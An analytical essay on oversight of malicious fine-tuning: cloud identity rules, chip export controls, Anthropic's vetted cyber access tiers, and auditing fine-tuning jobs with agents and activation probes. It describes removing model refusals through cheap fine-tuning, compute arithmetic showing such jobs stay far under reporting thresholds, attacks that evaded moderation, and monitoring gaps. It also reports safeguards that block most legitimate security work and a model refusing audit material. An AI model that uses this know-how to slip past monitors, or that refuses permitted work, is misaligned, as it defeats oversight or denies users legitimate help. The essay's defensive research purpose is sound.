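- **Foreign resellers.** American providers would have to make sure that foreign companies reselling their services ran similar checks. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix its problems, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.
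- **Training reports.** A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's purchase that could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and how the customer protected the model's weights.

The identity checks applied no matter how little computing power a customer rented, and they covered even free trials. American customers were exempt if all their beneficial owners were also American, but a provider would have to ask every customer enough questions to determine who was exempt.

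A provider could also apply to the department for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

### Objections and present status

The main objections on record come from 2021, when the department asked for comments on the identity checks but had not yet proposed the training reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the official notice of the proposed rule, summarises 21 responses. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but most expected it to burden providers and many worried about the cost. Some thought skilled hackers would avoid the checks. Others warned that the department's proposed power to block accounts from particular countries would drive customers to foreign cloud companies.

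The cost objection is much stronger against this rule than against Egan and Heim's scheme, which called for detailed checks on a handful of very large customers. The department proposed simpler checks on every foreign customer of every American provider, at a time when providers normally asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment.

The objection about hackers is also plausible, since a professional can use stolen documents or someone else's account. The duties on foreign resellers would have made that harder, but only if American providers could tell whether the resellers were doing the checks.

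The U.S. Department of Commerce's rule seems never to have got past the proposal stage. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the original basis for the training reports. His 2021 order still provided a basis for the identity checks.

### From a duty to verify to permission to report

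A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 11 January and sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about any customer with links to certain foreign entities.

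The draft also required the department to report to Congress every year on what share of cloud customers were such entities, how many of those had malicious intent and how the department knew. The share with malicious intent would have been as hard to establish as it is among fine-tuning customers.

The draft had no bill number, and in June Gottheimer introduced a much weaker bill. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Existing law generally forbids providers to give customers' records to the government, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk.

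The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill now called the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June. The bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifications to the government, but its co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, said it would require companies to verify users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described the bill using the January draft.

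The change matters because a provider that is allowed to report customers still needs a way to find out which ones to report. If it knows only a customer's email address and card number, it may never learn that the customer has links to a foreign army.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not acted when Mondaq published *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The article advised companies to expect more customer verification if the bill became law.

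### Licences for chips in data centres abroad

In November 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing power over chip exports instead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the interim final rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, likewise says the rule targets sales to third-party data centres abroad.

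The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

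"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

To apply the rule, a data centre needs current information on where each corporate customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and on how much computing power the affected companies can use. If a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to a company whose parent is based in Shenzhen and 400 to a German company, only the 500 count, and the data centre is below the threshold. If a Beijing company then buys the German one, the total rises to 900, assuming the rule adds customers together, as its wording suggests. The data centre may then need a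 licence even though neither customer has rented more chips.

Chip sellers will need the same information from data centres. Under American export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Data centres that already serve affected companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't risk future export restrictions.

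A data centre can complete these checks without seeing anyone's passport or learning what a customer is training. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, and a data centre that relied on it would presumably have to ask about the customer's purpose. Otherwise, a company with no corporate link to the listed countries passes this part of the rule, whatever it wants to do.

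The November rule also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. That rule had controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud providers in some cases to ask whether a customer planned to export the trained model, because a provider that didn't ask could be helping to break the law. The old rule made some providers consider the model a customer was producing, while the new one mainly concerns who uses the chips.

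### How far fine-tuning falls below the thresholds

A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the weights should change.

Suppose a customer rents machines to fine-tune an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. The job needs about:

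6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold in the 2023 order, 10²⁶ operations, is about 24 million times higher. To reach it, the customer would have to train the model on about 240 trillion tokens.

The table compares the same job with the three thresholds. It uses an outside estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and assumes the customer rents eight H100s.

| Threshold | What it measures | Size of the fine-tuning job |
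|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, at GPT-4's level | Total operations | About 5 million times too small |
| 2023 executive order | Total operations | About 24 million times too small |
| November 2026 rule | Computing power available at one time | About 1% of the threshold |

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, eight of them would finish the job in about 22 minutes. The November threshold of 760 H100s is much lower than the others in one respect, since that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But it is still nearly 100 times what this customer needs, and it applies only if the customer has the relevant foreign links.

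Removing a model's refusals could take even less computing power. Guo and colleagues did this to small models by training them on 100 harmless examples, five times each. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a billionth of the 2023 threshold.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can use far more computing power because the model has to generate many answers. But even an attacker with millions of dollars, like the one OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, could stay below 10²⁶ operations. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the same efficiency, or about 1/28 of 10²⁶.

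Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the 22-minute job would also cover anyone who used a single H100 for three hours. Nearly all of those customers would be doing harmless work, and a provider that saw only chip-hours couldn't tell which ones were fine-tuning a model, let alone which were removing its refusals.

A rule could instead count the operations used to train the original model. The 2024 proposal left this open, because it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data and left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules. Fine-tuning a very large open-weight model might then have required a report. But the provider would have had to know which model the customer had loaded, and a malicious customer could lie about that undetected unless the provider looked at the files.

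Rules that apply only to large rentals of computing power can cover the developers of new frontier models, who need thousands of chips for weeks or months, but not people who modify existing models, because someone else has already done the large-scale training.

### Identity checks without a threshold

The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have applied to all foreign customers, however little computing power they rented. Someone abroad who rented eight chips for 22 minutes would have had to prove who they were, which might have deterred some people and helped investigators trace others.

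But the provider still would not have known that the customer was fine-tuning a model, so it could not have applied stricter checks for that reason. An American customer with the same plan would have been exempt, and anyone who owned suitable hardware would have had no provider to check them.

The proposal probably would not have covered most customers of fine-tuning services either. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, typically with control over the operating system. That seems to exclude OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Tinker's status is less clear, because its customers write their own training programs but don't manage the computers.

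A data centre operator that checked every customer could still easily miss the people who use a service like Tinker. If Thinking Machines rents the computers, it is the operator's customer, and as a well-known American company it would pass almost any identity check. The operator would see one large customer using a lot of computing power, and only Thinking Machines could find out who was fine-tuning which model.

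## Identity checks and tiers of access to frontier models

AI developers have more experience screening people who want to use a powerful model than people who want to fine-tune one. Much of that experience comes from computer security, where the same answer can help one person fix a flaw and another exploit it. The provider often can't tell from a request what the customer will do with the answer, so it also considers who is asking. Unlike a data centre operator, the provider knows which model the customer is using and can usually see what they do with it.

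### Giving defenders better access

Differential access is the policy of giving people who protect computer systems better access to AI hacking abilities than everyone else gets. A detailed proposal from June 2025 sets out three levels.

| Level | Suited to | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Anyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | The public gets a restricted version and vetted defenders get more |
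| Deny by default | The most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded hacker the skills of a state | A few defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments |

The developer first rates the model's ability in several areas of hacking, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest rating guides the decision, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

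It then considers how much other people depend on each defender, and how well the defender could use a powerful model and keep it secure. A company that makes an operating system rates highly on both. A small water company may be vital to its town but have nobody who could stop an attacker from stealing its login, so it might do better to let a vetted security firm run the model for it.

Getting access takes three steps. In the application, the defender explains who it is and, for higher levels of access, what it wants the model for and which staff would use it. In authorisation, the developer checks the organisation's legal status and security practices, and perhaps the backgrounds of those staff. An outside body could do these checks instead, which would help if the applicant competes with the developer. In authentication, users prove their identity at every login, for example with a physical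 security key. The most dangerous models might be available only from terminals in a guarded building.

Know-your-customer rules mostly concern the first two steps. The third step matters because anyone who steals a vetted customer's password gets that customer's access.

The proposal includes fine-tuning access among the things a developer can grant or withhold, but treats it as a crude control because it affects much more than the model's answers about hacking.

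### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to denying access by default. The company considered the model too dangerous for the general public, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

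On 2 June Anthropic added 150 more organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic didn't name them, but the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. The trade publication IDM reported that each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

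Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Yet on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted safeguards that were strong but not very precise. In October it described the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and said that they block most security work.

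By early June, Glasswing's partners had reported more than 10,000 high-risk or critical flaws, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). If the original 50 or so partners found nearly all of them, that is about 200 each. But in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, so defenders' capacity to make repairs limits how much early access helps.

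*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that assessment is right, Glasswing may have done more good by keeping the model from attackers than by giving it to defenders.

### Three tiers for security professionals

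Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals versions of its ordinary models with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026 it expanded the program into three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table summarises the rules in early December, from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

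| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
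| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

All applicants describe their security work and verify who they are. Individuals need a government photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Beyond this, Defense Access requires little more than a promise to follow certain security practices.

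To qualify for Red Team Access, an established testing firm must show one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two testers with professional certificates and can provide a recent client reference or a redacted report.

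This gives the reviewer a practical way to judge a security start-up with three employees and no track record, without having to decide whether the founders seem trustworthy. A firm founded three months ago can't get the second tier by this route, however honest it is, but it can apply for the first and try again later.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The mystery-shopping experiments suggest this is wise, because firms applied fixed requirements more reliably than they judged risk.

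A recent case shows why self-descriptions are weak evidence. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes a hacker who attacked South Korean financial firms with a free Chinese tool and commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Data on about 68,000 people leaked. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker had also asked an AI assistant to write a CV that presented the hacker as a security researcher and listed the results of the attacks as experience.

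The programme still relies on applicants' word for some things. Organisations that want Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use. Anthropic can enforce other requirements through software, such as its restrictions on API keys. These keys are passwords that let programs use the model, and they also work for anyone who steals or buys them. Customers in the lowest tier must replace their keys at least every seven days, and can't use keys at all from 15 December 2026. Customers in the two higher tiers already have to turn them off.

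Anthropic also watches approved customers more closely. Enrolled organisations generally must let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and by default the programme requires people to review automated warnings. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters. However, organisations with an existing exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without having their data retained.

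### Refusals and appeals in the programme

Anthropic doesn't include approval or refusal rates in its rules for the programme, so it is impossible to say how often it turns away honest applicants. The rules limit the harm of a mistake in ways that banks closing an account do not. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A rejected applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

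An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists five factors that can keep an organisation out. It may be excluded if its main business has little to do with defence, if Anthropic can't confirm its identity, or if it operates somewhere with a high risk that it would pass on the technology or be forced to. It may also be excluded if its main customers are armed forces, intelligence agencies or police, or if it applied for a tier whose requirements it can't meet.

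Two of these factors, an applicant's location and its customers, depend on the kind of organisation it is rather than on anything it has done. They may well predict risk, but they could also lead reviewers to reject whole classes of applicant, as banks did with small money-transfer firms. An honest security company in a country that reviewers consider risky can't do much to change the decision.

### What the programme does not unlock

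None of the three tiers lists fine-tuning as a permitted use. They loosen the safeguards on security work without changing the model's weights. This makes them easier to control than fine-tuning, because Anthropic can loosen its filters on one subject while keeping the others, and can restore the loosened filters if it withdraws a customer's access.

If a provider also let vetted security firms fine-tune its model, it could allow them to train the model on attack code and still run its own filter for dangerous biology, as long as the provider hosted the model.

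The programme has separate rules for companies that build products for others, and a fine-tuning service would need such rules too. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells to clients, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products in which clients can give the model their own instructions. A fine-tuning provider could similarly distinguish between a company that trains a model for its own staff and one that plans to put it in a public app.

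OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, announced that it had joined OpenAI's programme one day and Anthropic's the next. If OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a shared accreditation, honest firms would save time and a malicious applicant could not try each company in turn. But one mistaken approval would then give an applicant access to both programmes.

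### Identity checks on ordinary users

Anthropic began asking some ordinary users for identity documents in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that the checks would apply to "certain capabilities", and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company hadn't yet specified which ones.

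Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, lets the company collect a government document, a selfie or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this would affect only a small set of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check would give them a way to appeal. The spokesperson gave no number, and even a small share of Anthropic's tens of millions of users could be a lot of people.

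The policy is much broader than that description. Anthropic can ask for documents to enforce its terms, investigate fraud and abuse, or deal with security risks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's current help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, still mentions checks for certain capabilities and routine checks on the platform.

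The July policy would miss most fine-tuning customers. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the policy doesn't apply to business plans or the API, which most fine-tuning customers would probably use. Anthropic checks some of these customers through the Cyber Verification Program instead.

Anthropic's identity check requires much the same documents as OpenAI's, but Anthropic is more lenient about failure. It allows several attempts and offers to review the case if every attempt fails.

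*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to control models in use, argues that customer checks are harder to apply to the use of models than to the rental of computing power. Those who train large models are usually identifiable companies that commit to long jobs, while ordinary use consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other software. Fine-tuning is closer to renting computing power, because a customer submits a distinct job and waits for it to finish, which gives the provider an obvious moment to ask questions.

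### Banned after showing a passport

In October 2026 some Claude users reported losing their accounts after passing the identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who had submitted Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber who said they lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Others were in Georgia and Armenia.

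Nobody has established that nationality caused the bans. Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Because people chose whether to post about their bans, the complaints don't indicate what share of Russian passport holders passed the check and kept their accounts. Anthropic may have flagged some of the people who complained for other reasons before it asked for a document.

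Anthropic has banned employees of Russian companies, even those who work abroad, since 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). This might explain some of the blocks that users inside Russia reported from 1 October. One of those users was a senior manager at the Russian technology company Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026).

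A passport is a poor way to enforce a rule about employers, because it doesn't record where anyone works. If one in 20 Russian citizens who use Claude abroad worked for a Russian company, a provider that banned them all would be wrong 19 times out of 20. It would also miss every employee of a Russian company who had another country's passport. There is no proof that Anthropic banned users by nationality, but any provider that collects passports will be tempted to use nationality as a proxy for employer.

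The users also complained that they didn't know what they had done wrong. One shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that staff had confirmed them. Anthropic has an appeal form, but a person who doesn't know what the signals were can do little more than say they are innocent. A fine-tuning provider would face the same conflict between explaining its decisions and protecting its methods, which fraud teams have good reasons to keep secret. It could at least tell customers whether the problem was their document, location, employer or use of the model.

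### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July.

American export law appears to give companies a strong reason to check customers' identities. It can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. If an order bars foreign nationals from using a model and the company can't tell which of its users are foreign, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone. A company that had verified its customers could keep serving Americans.

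The public evidence doesn't establish that this happened. According to IT之家, officials justified the withdrawal by citing a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. A jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner, so checking passports wouldn't have fixed it. IT之家 also mentions reports that the real cause was a disagreement between the company and senior officials.

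Anthropic updated its identity policy on 17 June, five days after the order, which led people to suspect a connection. An Anthropic employee denied this and said the change was only about appeals and had nothing to do with plans for Fable and Mythos. The company had announced identity checks two months before the order.

An AI company would find it hard to check the nationality of every user at a business customer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program verifies the organisation and the person who applies, and the organisation then chooses which of its staff get access. A London bank might have 75 approved users of 20 nationalities, and Anthropic would need a document from each user to know their nationality. A fine-tuning service whose customers are mostly companies would have the same problem.

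### Distillation as a test of account checks

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Copying a frontier model this way can take a very large number of answers, so a company that wants to avoid attention, or that the provider wouldn't accept as a customer, has a reason to spread its requests over many accounts. Distillation is therefore a useful test of whether providers know who is behind an account.

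On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. If the accusation is right, providers' checks at account opening didn't prevent large-scale copying.

Providers seem to have discovered the copying mainly by monitoring accounts. Avis, who draws on an article by Peter Hall in Scientific American, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI broadly caught it by watching for suspicious patterns of use. Hundreds of accounts that ask similar questions at similar times look like they belong to one customer, though a single account asking thousands of questions may just look like a busy customer.

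Identity checks could still make this kind of copying more expensive. The number of accounts a copier needs is roughly:

accounts = answers wanted ÷ (answers per account per day × days)

Suppose a copier wants 10 million answers in 60 days, and an account that asks for more than 500 a day attracts attention. The copier needs about 333 accounts. If each person could verify only one, as with OpenAI's organisation verification, the copier would have to find 333 people willing to lend their names, or 333 sets of stolen identity documents. Some would probably fail verification, and if the provider traced one, it might find the others.

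This advantage mostly disappears with malicious fine-tuning. A customer who wants to remove a model's refusals may need only one short job on one account, so one borrowed identity may be enough. The provider also can't look for a pattern across hundreds of accounts. Even if identity checks worked well against distillation, that would be weak evidence that they would stop someone from training a dangerous model.

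### Privacy and biometric data

One objection to identity checks is that they can collect data about a user's face. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) raises this concern about the July policy. If facial data is stolen, the user can't replace their face as they would a password. Some US states, including Illinois, protect facial geometry templates as biometric data.

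Anthropic replies that it collects as little data as it can and doesn't use it to train models. Its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example in an appeal. A thief who broke into Anthropic's own systems therefore shouldn't find a store of passports, but Persona is itself an attractive target because it verifies people for many clients. Some users also distrust Persona because the investor Peter Thiel has backed both companies.

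A provider could reduce the risk by keeping only the result of the check, or by letting a university or employer vouch for the person instead. Vouching would suit fine-tuning customers better than chatbot users, since more of them belong to such an organisation.

Ansari points out that monitoring every request intrudes on users' privacy in a way that keeping a record of a training run doesn't. A researcher Hall spoke to worried that providers couldn't catch the most sophisticated distillation without violating everyone's privacy.

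Avis doubts that identity checks are worth the loss of privacy. To trace the hacker who attacked the South Korean firms, investigators used files the hacker had left open on the internet, not an identity register. That is a fair point about catching criminals, though we can't infer much about careful ones from a single careless one. It also leaves out prevention. An identity check might have kept the hacker from using Claude Code, but the hacker would still have had the free Chinese tool, which carried out most of the attack.

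### Competition and government control

Vetting gives a developer power over companies that may compete with it. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, and also decides which security firms may build services on its least restricted models. Even entirely reasonable rules could slow down a rival. Hall similarly argues that in the case of distillation, the companies' most obvious interest is protecting their lead, whatever they say about security.

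Large companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, were also in Glasswing from the start, while most small firms and independent researchers had to wait. This was defensible on security grounds, since a repair by Microsoft protects far more people than one by a small firm. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals and offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Having an outside body accredit applicants, or letting them appeal to someone other than the developer, would address the conflict of interest more directly.

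The US government works with Anthropic to review every new organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Avis objects to having "a government in the room" for the most powerful access and fears that voluntary checks will become compulsory.

Government involvement helps because officials may know from intelligence that an apparently ordinary company works for a hostile state, which a developer can't find out from a registration number. But officials may also have aims other than security. A European power company that wants to test its own grid has to satisfy a foreign government, and it may never learn whether a refusal came from a security concern or a trade dispute.

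Vetting doesn't guarantee access either, because a government can still order a developer to remove a model, as in the June withdrawal. A company that relied on a fine-tuned version would lose that too, and would have to fine-tune another provider's model to replace it.

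## Auditing the training job instead of the customer

A provider can also inspect what a customer is training, regardless of who the customer is. This requires no identity documents, and it can catch malicious customers who would pass an identity check as well as honest customers who damage a model's safety by accident. The simplest inspections, such as OpenAI's automatic screening of training files, can miss a dataset in which every example looks harmless by itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) could do better by investigating the whole training job.

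### What the auditing agent examines

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It received the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and chose what to examine. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the entire dataset, ask both models the same question and write short programs. It could also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, and reword them to suit what it found in the data.

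The rewording matters because some harmful models answer ordinary questions normally and misbehave only when prompted in the way they were trained to respond to. An agent that has read the training data can work out which wordings to try. At the end of the audit, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its evidence. A provider would pick a threshold and hold back any job that reached it.

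Egler and colleagues ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of harmful training job from earlier research and five benign ones. They trained all the models through OpenAI's own service, and the harmful jobs got past its defences. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, and in one of the others it flagged only ordinary examples.

The benign jobs included some hard cases, such as insecure code for teaching security and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

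### What it caught

The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that correctly flagged the model, by the agent's tools and by how many false alarms the threshold allowed.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
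| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and reworded test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With access to all its tools and at a 1% false-positive rate, the agent caught harmful fine-tuning in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%). It caught each of the eight kinds at least some of the time, and often correctly explained what the customer was trying to do. It did worst when the training data showed no sign of the harm.

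More tools didn't always help. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool caught only 6.2%, because the extra tools also raised its scores for some benign jobs. Some of those high scores were fair. For example, the Kashmiri model did occasionally answer harmful requests, though not very usefully. Others were mistakes, as when the agent mistook a dataset on proteins and disease for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also concede that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, so a high score partly reflects the auditor's skill.

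I would put much less weight on the 1% than on the 56.2%.

The false-positive rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of five benign models, and the researchers set the threshold using those same audits. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and five datasets can't represent everything real customers train on.

The detection rate is an average over eight kinds of job, but a malicious customer could choose the kind that is hardest for the agent to detect. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports detection of the most effective attack alongside the average, which is more useful to a provider. Egler and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results are little evidence about reinforcement jobs, where a customer may hide the aim in the grader.

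An audit using only the data and questions cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job, but it caught only 20.3% at a 1% false-positive rate. Running it ten times and having another agent review the results and investigate further raised this to 50.7%, or 49.4% with no false alarms. That would still cost much less than the training.

Today's models are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so a repeat of the experiment might well go better. One obstacle is that the auditor has to handle dangerous material. Egler and colleagues did not use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of this material.

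### Looking inside the model

Egler and colleagues' agent could only question the models from outside. A provider also holds the weights, and several newer methods use them.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They tested this adapter on nine models that had covertly learned to answer harmful requests. The adapter identified the behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once in seven of the nine models. This figure isn't comparable with the auditing agent's similar result, because they counted a success if any of five guesses was right and didn't measure in this test how often the method would wrongly flag an honest customer.

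*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after training. This method perfectly separated clean models from those trained on data that was only 1% harmful, whereas the models' written answers showed no sign of the harmful data until its share reached 7.5%. However, the main experiments used a model with only half a billion weights, and the only harm tested was bad medical advice. Detection would probably be harder on a frontier model with a customer who was trying to evade it.

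Narrow training seems to leave clearer traces in a model than broad training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent that could see the internal changes named the general purpose of the training in 91% of narrow cases, but broad, chat-style training left little or no trace. *Diff Mining* (2026) found that small shifts in the probabilities a model gives to words can reveal what it was trained for, even on unrelated text. It is hard to say which approach a provider should adopt because, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers have never compared the methods that examine weights with those that examine internal activity, and they score them differently.

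A provider might also predict trouble before training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that reads a dataset and estimates whether it will make a given model misbehave, for example by flattering users or deceiving them. The system scored 0.801 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frontier models that were simply asked the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues think forecasts need to improve before anyone relies on them, but even a rough one could warn an honest customer before they pay for a job that will go wrong.

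### Watching the model in use

If a harmful job passes the audit, a provider that hosts the model may still catch misuse with separate filters on requests and answers, which fine-tuning doesn't alter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such filters are now standard for frontier models.

Filters that read every message are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it works. A probe built for the original model can still work after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes that activity. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built probes for a small Llama model and used them unchanged on versions fine-tuned to understand disguised requests. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885, compared with 0.999 for the original model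 and undisguised requests. The meaning of a disguised request apparently shows up in a model's internal activity once the model can understand it.

He et al. didn't test customers who deliberately train a model to fool the probes. The probes also did worse in long, technical conversations, so working biologists and chemists would probably trigger a disproportionate number of false alarms.

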